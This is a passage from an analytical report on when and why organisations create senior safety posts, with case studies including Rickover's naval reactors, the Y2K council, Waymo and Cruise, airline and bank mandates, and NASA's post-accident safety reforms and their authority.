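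| Gao | Breaches at other companies in the industry | Senior security officer in place | Same company over time, and other companies |
| Madsen | A mine's own accidents and those of others | Later fatal accidents | Mines without such accidents |

None of these studies compares how often organisations create a senior post after an incident of their own with how often they create one at other times, and none estimates how large the effect of incidents is. They do make it plausible that organisations tend to create such posts after incidents, since mines respond strongly to their own fatal accidents and companies seem to respond to breaches at their competitors. They also show that an organisation's size, and probably its exposure to losses, affects whether it creates a post.

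None of them covers chief safety officers either. To settle the question, a researcher would need to follow every sizeable company in several dangerous industries, starting before any of them had a senior safety post. The data would need to show whether each company had such a post each year, to whom the holder reported, and when the company decided to create it. Annual reports and organisation charts could supply much of this, but rarely the date of the decision.

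The researcher should take incidents from regulators' records, because news reports are more likely to cover accidents that led to a visible response. The data would also need to include company size, changes of chief executive, accidents at competitors and any new mandate. A hazard model could then estimate how much more likely a company was to create a post in the two years after an accident than in other years.

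Such a study would need many accidents as well as many companies. Suppose that 2% of companies without a safety post create one in an ordinary year and 6% do so in a year with an accident. If 5% of companies have an accident each year, a study following 250 companies for 20 years would cover about 4,000 company-years in which a company had not yet created a post, including about 200 with an accident. Companies would create about 12 posts in those 200 company-years, compared with 4 if accidents made no difference. A gap that large would occur by chance in only about one in a thousand such studies.

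If accidents were as rare as fatal accidents at a coal mine, the same 4,000 company-years would include only 16. The researcher would then expect about one new post in the accident years if accidents tripled the rate of new posts, and fewer than one if they had no effect. The researcher could not tell these two cases apart without far more companies or a broader definition of an accident.

Even in a large study, it would be hard to show that accidents caused the appointments, because badly run companies may have more accidents and also differ in how they appoint executives. Comparing accidents with near misses that had the same cause would help. For example, if only luck determines whether an engine failure injures passengers, a consistent difference in later appointments between airlines with and without injuries would probably be a response to the injuries. The comparison would also show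 how often companies create a safety post after a near miss.

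## Posts created before an organisation's own accident

One well-documented exception would refute the strict claim, so refuting it does not require thousands of company-years of data. Exceptions are most likely where something other than an organisation's own accident can prompt it to act, such as a leader with the technical authority to insist on safety, a known date on which the harm will occur, an accident at another company, or a mandate.

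Most of the organisations in these cases had probably hurt someone at some time. So for both the strict claim and the wide one, an earlier incident counts here only if it involved the same kind of harm from the same kind of activity.

### Rickover's control of naval reactors

In the late 1940s Hyman Rickover, a captain in the US Navy, wanted to build a nuclear-powered submarine. According to the Nuclear Museum, his supervisors did not believe in the idea and reassigned him to Washington, where he took it directly to Chester Nimitz, the head of the Navy. In August 1948 the Navy set up a nuclear power branch in its Bureau of Ships.

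The Navy could not build a reactor alone because a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), controlled the technology. CSBA, an American defence think tank, describes how Rickover got around this. The Navy's new branch pressed the AEC to create a matching division for reactor development, and the Navy then ordered Rickover to work there while also serving the chief of the Bureau of Ships. Time's *The Man in Tempo 3* adds that Rickover himself suggested the division's Naval Reactors Branch, which he later led.

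By 1949 he was therefore in charge of naval reactors at both the Navy and the AEC. He drafted the Navy's formal requirement for a nuclear submarine, which the head of the Navy signed that August, and he ran the AEC branch that would have to meet it.

Rickover's posts do not clearly meet the definition of a safety leadership role. His main duty was to produce a working submarine reactor, and protecting people from it was only part of that. He may have expected a disaster if someone less strict ran the programme, but his wish for a nuclear submarine is enough to explain why he wanted control. The programme later became known for its caution, and Bowman credited its "culture of safety" with 55 years of success in *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*. He was not a neutral judge, because he was the programme's director and was testifying to Congress after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.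 A good record afterwards also does not show why the Navy and the AEC created the posts.

The arrangement fits the definition of unified command better, since it put one person in charge of two agencies' reactor work. Neither agency had yet built a submarine reactor, and the AEC's early lack of interest was an obstacle rather than a failure of coordination. On this reading, Rickover's appointment is a counterexample to the strict claim as it applies to unified command.

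It probably refutes the wide claim about unified command too, because no country yet had a nuclear ship on which separate agencies could have failed to work together. Two scientists at Los Alamos died of radiation after accidents with plutonium cores in 1945 and 1946, but their deaths don't support the wide claim, because they were doing experiments for the weapons programme and better coordination between agencies would not have saved them.

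### The loss of USS Thresher

The U.S. Navy took comparable care over the rest of the submarine only after a disaster. USS Thresher, which entered service in August 1961, was the first of a new class and, according to the Navy, the most technically advanced ship in the world. It sank during deep-diving tests off New England on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard.

NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, says that a pipe carrying salt water probably failed and flooded the engine room. The submarine then sank deeper than its hull could withstand. The Navy had no true guide to submarine safety at the time. It immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive, reviewed their designs and created SUBSAFE, a programme that certifies submarines as safe.

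SUBSAFE is a programme rather than a post, so it would not count as a safety leadership role by itself. Sullivan (2003) told Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* that his office had authority over SUBSAFE's technical requirements, but he was also responsible for ship design, integration and engineering. Orzalli, a retired admiral who chaired the programme's oversight committee, writes that no certified submarine was lost in its first 50 years. The Navy had not certified USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968. SUBSAFE probably deserves some of the credit for the record, though the Navy also gained decades of experience with nuclear submarines.

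The reactors and pipes were in the same Navy vessels, so a difference between organisations in general attitudes to safety cannot explain why the reactors came under strict control 14 years before the pipes.

The Navy may have taken more care over reactors because Rickover had authority over them but not over the whole submarine. It may also have trusted salt-water pipes more, because sailors had worked with them for generations and every submarine that came home made them look safer, whereas reactors had no record of safe voyages. A third possible reason is that a serious reactor accident might have ended the whole nuclear programme. In the earlier model of the chemical plant, a company that could lose more than $1 billion should likewise create a safety post from the start. Because all three explanations predict the same difference, the comparison cannot show how much Rickover's authority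 mattered.

### A deadline for computer failures

Many computers stored only the last two digits of the year. On 1 January 2000 they would have treated the year as 1900, which could have corrupted their data or made them crash. According to a U.S. Senate report, Senator Robert Bennett wrote to President Clinton in November 1997 to complain about the lack of national leadership on the problem. He suggested appointing a "czar" to oversee repairs to federal computers and start joint work with private companies. Three months later Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion by executive order and then chose John Koskinen to chair it.

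In *Press Briefing by John Koskinen*, Koskinen (1998) said he had left the government the previous July, after three years as deputy director for management at the White House budget office. The president and vice president had then asked him to return and coordinate the federal response.

Koskinen's post counts as a safety leadership role, although a council alone would not, because he was a named person with the rank of assistant to the president and his main duty was dealing with the year 2000 fault. The post fits imperfectly only because his work extended to computers that the government did not own. Nobody had yet suffered serious harm from the fault, although a few machines had already rejected payment cards that expired in 2000.

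The post therefore refutes both the strict claim and the wide claim. People feared that many computer systems would fail on the same day, which had never happened in decades of ordinary crashes. The wide claim could be saved only by counting any earlier computer failure as relevant.

A known date removes several obstacles that usually delay a safety post. In the model of the chemical plant, each quiet year lowers the company's estimate of the danger. But most of the computer faults could not appear until the date changed, so a quiet 1997 was no evidence that computers would cope with 2000. Politicians also could not expect the failure to happen under someone else. Clinton would still be in office, as his term ran until January 2001.

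The date also limited the cost of the post. According to Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000), the council worked around the clock from 30 December 1999 to 3 January 2000, stayed open to watch for leap-day problems on 29 February, and closed soon afterwards. A president may find it easier to approve a post that will last two years than one that successors must fund indefinitely.

A deadline can make an organisation act before harm occurs, but the organisation may still act late, as the government did here. Programmers had known about the year 2000 deadline for decades, but Clinton created the council less than two years before it. By March 1998, Yardeni (1998) was already calling the new council too weak in *Year 2000 Recession?*.

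### Whether the preparations were worth it

The year 2000 began quietly. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Declares Y2K Rollover a Success* (2000) reported that federal officials considered the outcome a major managerial achievement, well worth the billions of dollars spent. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) was subtitled "Crisis Averted". Sceptics thought the money had been wasted, because the danger had never appeared and might never have existed.

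Koskinen rejected this. According to USINFO's *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), he argued that little had gone wrong because the repairs had worked, not because the problem had been minor. But officials who had led or supervised the work had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The sceptics' best evidence is that developing countries also had no serious disruption, although many had prepared less.

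A hypothetical calculation shows how much each kind of evidence should count. Suppose an observer initially thinks the danger was equally likely to be real or imaginary. If it was imaginary, every country would have a quiet new year. If it was real, a country's chance of a quiet new year would depend on what it had done and how much it relied on computers.

| Country that had a quiet new year | Chance of this if the danger was real | Observer's new estimate that the danger was real |
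|---|---|---|
| Repaired its computers | 95% | 49% |
| Did little, relies heavily on computers | 10% | 9% |
| Did little, relies little on computers | 70% | 41% |

The new estimate is the middle figure divided by the sum of that figure and 100%. For a country that made the repairs, this is 95 ÷ 195, or 49%, so the observer learns almost nothing. The quiet new year in the United States therefore supports neither Koskinen nor the sceptics. A quiet new year in a country that relied little on computers is only slightly more informative, which weakens the argument from developing countries.

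Countries that relied heavily on computers and did little to repair them would be the best test. Even they may have benefited from repairs elsewhere, since companies in different countries often buy software from the same suppliers. Judging the American programme would also require knowing how much of the money went on essential repairs rather than on replacing computers that companies wanted to replace anyway.

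The spending could have been sensible even if the danger turned out to be small, because in 1998 nobody could be sure how many systems would fail. Insuring a house is not a waste of money just because the house never burns down. Koskinen's appointment refutes the two claims whether or not the spending was sensible, because they are only about when organisations create posts.

The dispute helps explain why posts like his are rare. When the computers worked, critics asked why the government had needed him, but they would have blamed him for doing too little if large numbers of computers had failed.

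### Waymo, Uber and Cruise

In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. Uber strengthened its safety leadership after her death, and the following year the NTSB faulted the company for paying too little attention to safety.

Waymo, a rival owned by Google's parent company, appointed Deborah Hersman to the newly created position of chief safety officer eight months after the crash. Waymo (2018) announced that she would report to the chief executive, oversee safety across testing and development, and work with the engineering, product and legal teams. Hersman had run the NTSB from 2009 to 2014.

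Waymo appears to have learned from a competitor's accident, but it gave a different reason for appointing Hersman. It announced her appointment together with that of its first chief commercial officer, and linked both to its first steps towards commercial service. Bloomberg's *Waymo Adds Chief Commercial and Safety Officers to Top Ranks* (2018) dates the announcement to 27 November, shortly before Waymo planned to start charging some of its passengers. Waymo did not mention Uber, but a company about to sell rides has good reason not to remind customers of a death, so its silence is weak evidence that the crash played no part.

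The timing does not settle the question either. Any post Waymo created between March 2018 and March 2020 would have fallen within two years of the crash, but the company was also due to start commercial service in that period. Waymo could have decided it needed a safety chief because it was about to carry paying passengers, and chosen a well-known accident investigator because the public had become more worried about self-driving cars after the crash.

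Cruise, a self-driving company owned by General Motors, knew of the same crash. On 2 October 2023, more than five years later, another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged her roughly 20 feet, according to AP. California suspended the company's licence that month, and Cruise stopped operating in Texas and Arizona. Lynch (2023) reported that it also faced possible fines for failing to disclose all details of the accident.

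Cruise's chief executive left, and nine other senior managers followed in December. Cruise also laid off 24% of its workforce, according to Automotive Dive. Shepardson (2024) reported on 12 February, 133 days after the accident, that Cruise had chosen Steve Kenner as chief safety officer. Kenner had held senior safety jobs at several other companies. Cruise had already said in November, within two months of the accident, that it would hire someone for the post, according to Verdict. It said Kenner would work directly with its board and report to its president, Craig Glidden, formerly General Motors' general counsel.

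Another company's accident does not seem to be enough to make a company create a senior safety post, since Waymo apparently did so after Herzberg's death but Cruise did not. The companies' different plans might explain this, as Waymo was about to start a commercial service. Both may also have already had a less senior head of safety. Automotive Dive calls Kenner the "permanent" chief safety officer, which suggests that someone had been filling the role temporarily. As at Boeing and BP, a new title does not prove that nobody was in charge of safety before.

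Waymo's appointment refutes the strict claim only if the company had not already caused serious harm. Its cars had driven millions of miles on public roads and had been in collisions, so someone would have to check its accident records before treating it as a clear exception. The case does not refute the wide claim, because Uber's accident came first. *Top safety official at Waymo self-driving unit stepping down* (Shepardson, 2020) reported that Hersman left in May 2020, less than 18 months after she started, but would continue to advise the company.

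### Directors of safety at airlines

US airlines that operate under the stricter of two sets of federal rules must have a director of safety. *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists the post alongside chief pilot and director of maintenance. The holder must normally work full-time, and the airline must tell its regulator within ten days if the post becomes vacant.

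The idea was more than 20 years old when the FAA adopted it. Flight Safety Foundation's *Flight Safety Digest* (2000) traces it to December 1972, when the NTSB recommended a safety officer for every commuter airline, meaning a small airline that flew scheduled services under less strict rules. The FAA replied that the director of operations could do the job, and in 1979 it declined to create a separate post. John Lauber, a member of the NTSB from 1985 to 1995, recalled that airlines used to say safety was everyone's responsibility, which he thought meant that nobody was responsible for it.

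Some airlines had voluntarily created similar posts by the 1980s. Between December 1991 and January 1994, 14 fatal accidents on commuter airlines' scheduled and training flights killed 56 people. In January 1995 the transport secretary asked all airlines to appoint a director of safety. The FAA proposed making the post compulsory in March and adopted the rule in December.

The Federal Aviation Administration's *Commuter Operations and General Certification and Operations Requirements* (1995) states that the accident rate per departure in 1993 was a quarter of what it had been in 1980, so the accidents do not seem to have shown that commuter flying was becoming more dangerous. The FAA had therefore rejected the post when the danger was much greater. By the 1990s, however, more people were flying on commuter airlines, often with tickets from a major airline. The FAA cited three recent fatal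 crashes that had attracted media attention, along with congressional hearings and an NTSB study. These events opened what Kingdon called a policy window, and the NTSB already had a proposal ready.

The requirement for a director of safety was only a small part of the new rule, which moved commuter airlines flying planes with 10 to 30 seats to the stricter regulations. The FAA might not have created the post if doing so had required a separate rule.

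The rule applied to airlines whether or not they had had a crash. Major airlines told the FAA they already had the post, so the rule mostly affected smaller companies, several of which objected. Metro International Airways argued that the management posts would burden companies with 10 to 15 employees, and Samoa Air made the same point about companies with three aircraft or fewer. The FAA kept the requirement but allowed exceptions for airlines that could show they would be just as safe with fewer managers.

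Some airlines that had to appoint a director had very probably not had a serious accident beforehand. Any such airline would be a counterexample to the strict claim, provided its director was senior enough to count as a safety leader. The rule did not require the director to report to the chief executive, although the FAA recommended this in 1999.

The wide claim, that some organisation must have an accident first, depends more on the order of events than on any one airline's record. Commuter airlines had crashed before the FAA required the post, so the rule is consistent with that claim. In Madsen's study, lessons from one coal mine probably also reached others through regulation.

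### Chief risk officers at banks

Banks provide a similar case, although a chief risk officer only partly fits the definition of a safety leadership role. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 in response to the 2008 financial crisis. The Code of Federal Regulations' *12 CFR Part 252* carries out the act's requirement for stricter standards for large banking companies.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) required companies that owned banks and had assets of $50 billion or more to appoint a chief risk officer. Regulators have since divided these companies into two groups, but the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) still requires the post at companies with between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. The officer must report directly to both the chief executive and the risk committee, and the officer's pay must not discourage an objective assessment of the company's risks. A similar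 requirement applies to larger companies.

When a law requires a post at companies above a certain size, a company may have to create one without having suffered any losses. Suppose a bank with $49 billion in assets and a clean record buys a small competitor and grows to $51 billion. It must then have a chief risk officer. If it had none before, the appointment refutes the strict claim that organisations create such posts only after their own incidents. It is consistent with the wide claim, which also counts incidents at other organisations, because other banks' losses led to the law.

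Regulators also took until March 2014 to publish the rule, almost four years after the act and more than five years after the worst of the crisis. Pagach and Warr's sample shows that many companies had created the post before then. As with the major airlines, a count of the companies that have the post today would exaggerate how many created it because of the mandate. To measure the rule's effect, a researcher would need to compare companies just above the threshold with those just below it, before and after 2014.

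### Which conditions have the best evidence

| Condition, from strongest evidence to weakest | Best case | Strict claim | Wide claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Airline directors of safety; bank risk officers | Almost certainly refuted | Not refuted |
| Known date | Koskinen's appointment, 1998 | Refuted | Refuted, unless any computer failure counts |
| Another company's accident | Waymo, 2018 | Refuted only if Waymo had caused no serious harm | Not refuted |
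| Leader with technical authority | Rickover, 1949 | Refuted for unified command, not for safety posts | Probably refuted for unified command, not for safety posts |

This section discusses mandates first because their effect can be judged without guessing anyone's motives. A law that requires a post gives every company it covers the same reason to create one, including those that have never had an accident. The evidence on mandates also covers two industries and many organisations. Its main gap is that nobody has counted how many companies lacked the post before the law required it.

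Only one episode supports the view that a known date can lead to a safety post before an accident, but its cause is unusually clear. The Senate's records show that a senator asked for someone to take charge, and that the president created the council three months later because of a deadline both knew about. This episode is also the only case of a safety post that refutes the wide claim. Few dangers have a known date, however, so a deadline will rarely prompt such posts elsewhere.

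The evidence that companies respond to competitors' accidents is broader but less clear. Waymo had another reason to act, and Cruise did not create a comparable post until it had an accident of its own. Gao's evidence that companies respond to breaches elsewhere in their industry is stronger, though it does not cover the companies' own breaches.

The evidence for a leader's influence is the weakest. Rickover wanted a submarine, and his safety duties came with the job of building it. The comparison with SUBSAFE suggests that his authority mattered, but reactors were also newer than pipes and may have seemed more dangerous. A better test would be a case in which a leader created a full-time safety post for a familiar technology with a good record, when no law or deadline required it.

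## Whether posts created after accidents have authority and last

Rickover could insist on safe reactors because he ran the programme that built them. Most safety officers check operations that someone else runs, so what they achieve depends on the powers their post gives them. NASA is a good place to study those powers because three fatal accidents each led to a reform of its safety organisation, and investigators of the later accidents described how the earlier reforms had worked.

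### Five checks on authority

| Check | What to ask | Sign of a weak post |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Who does the holder answer to? | A manager whose work the holder has to check |
| Stop authority | Can the holder halt an operation without the consent of those who run it? | The holder may only advise |
| Budget | Who decides how much money and staff the holder gets? | The units under inspection pay for the inspections |
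| Access to information | Do reports of problems reach the holder automatically? | The holder sees only what managers pass on |
| Protection from dismissal | Who can remove the holder, and how easily? | The chief executive can do so at any time |

Safety officers rarely have much protection from dismissal. The director of Naval Reactors, the programme Rickover founded, is an exception and serves for at least eight years. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) lists this long term as one way the programme keeps its knowledge, but the term also makes it safer for the director to refuse a request.

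If a post fails one check, passing the others may make little difference. Suppose a safety chief hears about 60% of dangerous launches, has enough staff to recognise the danger in half of those, and is willing to risk dismissal to stop 70% of the launches known to be dangerous. The chief then stops 21% of dangerous launches (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7). If protection from the board led the chief to stop every launch known to be dangerous, the figure would rise only to 30%.

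A weak post may still change some decisions, unlike a symbolic appointment, which changes none. For example, an officer who fails all five checks may still persuade an engineer to redesign a valve. To tell a weak post from a symbolic one, a researcher has to find a decision that went differently because of the officer, such as a delayed launch or an extra test. Counting the operations an officer has stopped isn't enough, because an officer who never stops anything may be powerless, or so powerful that managers fix problems before asking for approval.

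### Apollo 1 and a panel that could only advise

In January 1967 three astronauts died when fire broke out in their capsule during a ground test. NASA had no central safety office at the time. An earlier reliability office had disappeared from its organisation charts by 1963, and contractors and project offices oversaw the risks of their own work.

Congress responded by creating the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which has up to nine members, including no more than four NASA employees. The panel reviews safety studies and plans that NASA refers to it and advises NASA's Administrator. Congress also required separate safety offices at NASA's headquarters and its human spaceflight centres, with the Chief Engineer responsible for safety overall.

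These reforms made safety a distinct function and gave outsiders a regular view of it. But the programmes still supplied much of the money for the offices that checked them, and nobody gained stop authority. Congress had not created a safety leadership role either, because the panel was a committee and the Chief Engineer had other duties. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the Chief Engineer had a staff of 20 by 1986. One of them spent 25% of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent 10%.

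The panel has at least lasted, and it still reports to Congress and the Administrator. In February 2026 it rated Artemis III as high risk, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III*. That mission was then planned as the first crewed Moon landing since 1972. By October the landing had moved to Artemis IV, and the panel was about to recommend that NASA re-examine the plans for that mission too, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026). The panel may have influenced the change of plan, but NASA had other reasons to doubt the schedule, since the landing craft had not yet reached orbit.

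### Challenger and the silent safety programme

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The presidential commission that investigated, often called the Rogers Commission, noticed after many hours of testimony that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite them to the conference call the night before the launch, when NASA and the booster's manufacturer discussed whether to go ahead.

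The safety staff failed several of the five checks. At the Marshall centre, which was responsible for the boosters, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw shuttle hardware development. NASA had declared the shuttle "operational" and apparently thought routine flights needed less checking, so the safety workforce there was shrinking while the number of flights grew.

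Information was just as poor. The rubber seals in these booster joints had been damaged on only one of the first nine shuttle flights, but on more than half of the next sixteen. Marshall's head of quality admitted that the trend was obvious once someone put the data together, but no one had. In 1983 NASA had also stopped requiring its centres to report many flight safety problems to the managers of the whole shuttle programme. The safety director at Johnson, another centre, had submitted that change himself to streamline the system. So managers had not simply overruled safety staff who knew better.

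The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident recommended a new safety office, led by an associate administrator who would report directly to the Administrator and have direct authority over safety work throughout NASA. NASA created the office in July 1986, a little over five months after the accident, and George Rodney led it, reporting to the Administrator. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel observed that safety staff were now among those who had to sign off design reviews, test results and launch criteria, but it expected the office's success to depend largely on management's support.

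Two reviews of NASA by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, show that a reform can appear complete without making safety offices financially independent. *Space Shuttle Accident* (1987) found that NASA had addressed, or was addressing, the intent of all 39 of the Challenger commission's recommendations. *Space Program Safety* (1990) found that safety offices at NASA's centres received over 90% of their budgets, about $124 million, from the projects they checked and from the headquarters offices that supervised those projects. The head of safety at Johnson Space Center complained that this was the same arrangement as before the accident, and that "he who controls the funds also determines the content of the activity".

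NASA defended the arrangement, arguing that project managers should stay responsible for safety and might leave it to headquarters if headquarters paid for it. Safety managers at the Goddard centre agreed and said they had never had trouble getting money. GAO found no case in which the funding arrangement had made safety work less effective. But at the Johnson centre, the space station project had underfunded its safety work and refused a request for more, so the centre had to find the money elsewhere. GAO replied to NASA that managers could pay for their own safety measures while someone else paid for the people who checked them. The money came to about 1% of NASA's research and development budget, but NASA did not change the system.

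GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1996) found that NASA had built many channels for raising concerns and an open culture that encouraged people to use them. But that year NASA began moving much of the shuttle's safety work to a single contractor. By 1999, a team reviewing the shuttle warned that the safety organisation wasn't independent enough.

### Columbia and the engineering centre

Foam from the fuel tank hit Columbia's wing during launch in January 2003, and the shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation, found that the associate administrator set policy and gave advice but did not direct the people who did safety work. The shuttle programme decided how much safety support to "buy" from the centres. One official at Johnson represented the centre, the programme and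 headquarters on safety, so he had to give headquarters an independent assessment of his own activities.

The headquarters office appeared to have authority to stop a launch because it signed the certificate that a shuttle was ready to fly. That authority gives little protection if the person signing depends on the programme for analysis. After the foam strike, shuttle managers refused engineers' request for pictures of the wing, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the evidence that could have proved it. Safety staff attended the meetings but were largely silent. The Center for Public Integrity quotes the board's conclusion that a "silent safety program" had returned by the eve of the accident.

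NASA responded in July 2003, a month before the board reported, by announcing the NASA Engineering and Safety Center. The centre would examine any programme's technical problems independently and, according to SpaceRef's *NASA Announces Independent Engineering and Safety Center*, have "direct operational influence on any agency mission". NASA paid for it centrally, through the Chief Engineer's office, so programmes could not cut its budget. This dealt with the problem GAO had identified, at least for the new centre. But programme managers kept responsibility for safety, and the centre's main power was to take dissenting technical opinions to senior management, as *Purpose, Principles, and Challenges of the NASA Engineering and Safety Center* explains.

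The board wanted more than the new centre. It recommended a technical authority outside the shuttle programme that alone could waive technical requirements and would independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. It also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own funding and direct authority over the programme's safety staff. NASA later set up separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, which were closer to the board's proposal than the centre was.

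The centre's first director, Ralph Roe, had been a senior shuttle manager at the time of the accident, according to SpaceNews. Like Boeing's first chief aerospace safety officer, he knew the system well but had helped to run it. Tim Wilson, a later director, recalls in NASA's *Looking Back, Moving Forward* that programmes feared delays and that staff had to "elbow" their way to the table. Programmes later began asking for help. The centre completed more than 850 assessments in its first 15 years, according to NASA's *A Look Back*, and had over 160 requests in progress in 2023. It is more than symbolic, but programmes can still reject the advice they ask for. Its budget is also capped, so less urgent work has to wait.

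| Check | Advisory panel, 1967 | Headquarters safety office, 1986 | Engineering and Safety Center, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Administrator and Congress | Administrator | Senior management, through an engineering chain of command |
| Stop authority | None | Signed launch certificates, but did not command safety staff in programmes | Influence only |
| Budget | NASA supplied its staff | Programmes paid for most safety work at the centres | Central, but capped |
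| Access to information | Mainly what NASA referred to it | Relied on the programmes' analysis | Its own analysis, after early resistance |
| Protection from dismissal | Most members could come from outside NASA | No fixed term | No fixed term |

Each reform improved on the last, but two accidents are too few to show whether the reforms made spaceflight safer. NASA lost its first shuttle on the 25th flight and its second on the 113th. The longer gap may reflect the 1986 reforms and the redesigned boosters, but it could also be chance. If the risk had always been one in 50 per flight, NASA would have had about a 40% chance of losing a shuttle in the first 25 flights and about a 17% chance of flying the next 87 without another loss, neither of which would be very surprising.

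### The Starliner flight

The advisory panel, the headquarters safety office and the engineering centre all still existed in June 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts to the International Space Station. Five of its thrusters failed on the approach. NASA decided not to bring the astronauts home in Starliner, and they returned in another company's capsule after 286 days instead of the planned eight to ten.

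In February 2026, NASA published an investigation that put Boeing's Starliner test flight in its most serious category of mishap, along with Challenger and Columbia. Staff told the investigators that managers filtered out or dismissed opinions that did not fit the outcome they wanted (Spaceflight Now, *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight*, 2026). One root cause was that the crew programme had put its contractors' success ahead of technical rigour (Spaceflight Now, *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline*, 2026). NASA had at first let that programme investigate itself (Wattles, *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a 'Type A mishap'*, 2026).

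The Columbia board had described much the same faults 23 years earlier. Yet NASA made the cautious decision about the return, even though it embarrassed the agency and its contractor. The safety organisation may have contributed to that decision. If so, it had more influence after the thrusters had visibly failed than before the launch, when it had only doubts to argue with against the schedule.

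### Attention that fades

Companies often stop paying special attention to safety some time after a serious safety failure. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler studied 146 pharmaceutical firms, about a third of which had made a serious drug error. According to Curtsinger's summary in *Do organizations always learn from past safety mistakes?*, firms did more about safety and innovated less after an error, but their focus on safety then declined until another error revived it. Possible reasons include staff turnover, new leaders and complacency after a long period without an error.

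Part of the decline may be a sensible return to normal, since a firm that develops fewer new drugs also fails some patients. The model of the chemical plant similarly predicts that a safety post becomes less valuable after many quiet years. But the researchers' explanations suggest that firms also forget the error. If firms were only updating their estimates of the risk, a change of leaders or staff should not matter, because the records of the error would still exist.

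A permanent post should help an organisation retain what it learned from an accident, since the post remains after the people who remember the accident have left. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, argues that an organisation has learned from an incident only if it changes something, such as its structure, procedures or spending priorities. Wilkinson and Rycraft, in *Improving organisational learning*, call this the most useful definition they found. NASA learned from both Apollo 1 and Challenger by that test, but the test is too easy to pass because an office can stay on the organisation chart while losing staff, money and influence.

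British football changed even less. In *Cultural Readjustment After Crisis*, Elliott and Smith (2006) examined how the industry responded to four disasters between 1946 and 1989. The first was a crush on an overcrowded terrace at Bolton that killed 33 people, and the last was a crush at Hillsborough in Sheffield that killed 97. Official inquiries and new laws came in between, but Elliott and Smith found little change in the industry's beliefs about safety, partly because clubs thought such disasters could not happen to them.

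After Hillsborough, the government required the leading English football clubs to replace their terraces with seats. Most clubs had never had a disaster, and the study of coal mines suggests that organisations learn much less from accidents elsewhere than from their own. The seats made the grounds safer whatever the clubs believed, and the improvement lasted even if people stopped paying attention.

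Some reforms keep their strength. Forty years after the US Navy created SUBSAFE, its submarine safety programme, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found it relatively immune to budget pressure. Project managers could not relax its requirements without approval from two separate organisations, one that set the technical requirements and one that checked compliance. The Navy also kept teaching its staff about the submarines it had lost. Its reactor programme had trained more than 5,000 people on the lessons of Challenger, while NASA made no systematic use of its own accidents to train new engineers. Independent funding and regular teaching may both help a reform to last, but a few navy programmes are too small a sample to tell which matters more.

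### Whether stronger risk officers reduce losses

The best statistical evidence that authority matters comes from banks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied more than 70 of the largest US bank holding companies (companies that own banks) from 1995 to 2010. They built an index of how strong and independent each company's risk function was. It included whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also included how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

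Companies with a higher score before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it and better profits and share returns. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured by how far a company's shares fell on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next. The index therefore shows a difference that would be missed by recording only whether a company has a risk officer. But it measures rank more than power. A well-paid officer probably has more influence than a badly paid one, but may still lack stop authority.

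A company's attitude to risk may determine how much power it gives its risk officer, which creates a problem of reverse causation. Suppose that 50 of 100 banks are cautious and 50 are bold. Strong risk officers work at 40 of the cautious banks and 10 of the bold ones, and have no effect on losses. If 10% of cautious banks and 30% of bold ones suffer a large loss, then 14% of banks with a strong officer suffer one, compared with 26% of the others. The officers would appear to cut the risk almost in half.

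Ellul and Yerramilli reduced this problem by comparing each company with itself over time, which removes lasting differences in caution between companies. They also allowed for past risk affecting how strong a company makes its risk function. Neither step rules out a change that affects both the risk function and the company's risk-taking at once. For example, a cautious new chief executive might promote the risk officer and sell risky assets in the same year. The study could also underestimate the officer's effect, because a bank that plans to take more risk may hire a stronger officer to manage it.

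Ellul and Yerramilli's study is good evidence that a risk officer's standing matters, though it doesn't reliably measure how much. It also doesn't show whether posts created after a disaster have less standing than others, because they did not sort the posts by why companies created them.

### Someone to blame

A more cynical view is that a safety post mainly supplies someone to blame for the next accident. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, many investigators find the part that broke, then the person most closely connected with it. The organisation can then replace or retrain that person and believe it has solved the problem. A chief safety officer is an obvious candidate for blame, because the job title seems to make every accident the officer's failure. NASA's head of safety before 2003 would have been easy to blame, having responsibilities across the agency but no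 power to direct most of the people doing the work.

The post might also let everyone else feel less responsible for safety. NASA argued something similar in 1990 when it refused to give its safety office control of the money. If project managers leave safety to a specialist who depends on them for information, the post could make an organisation less safe.

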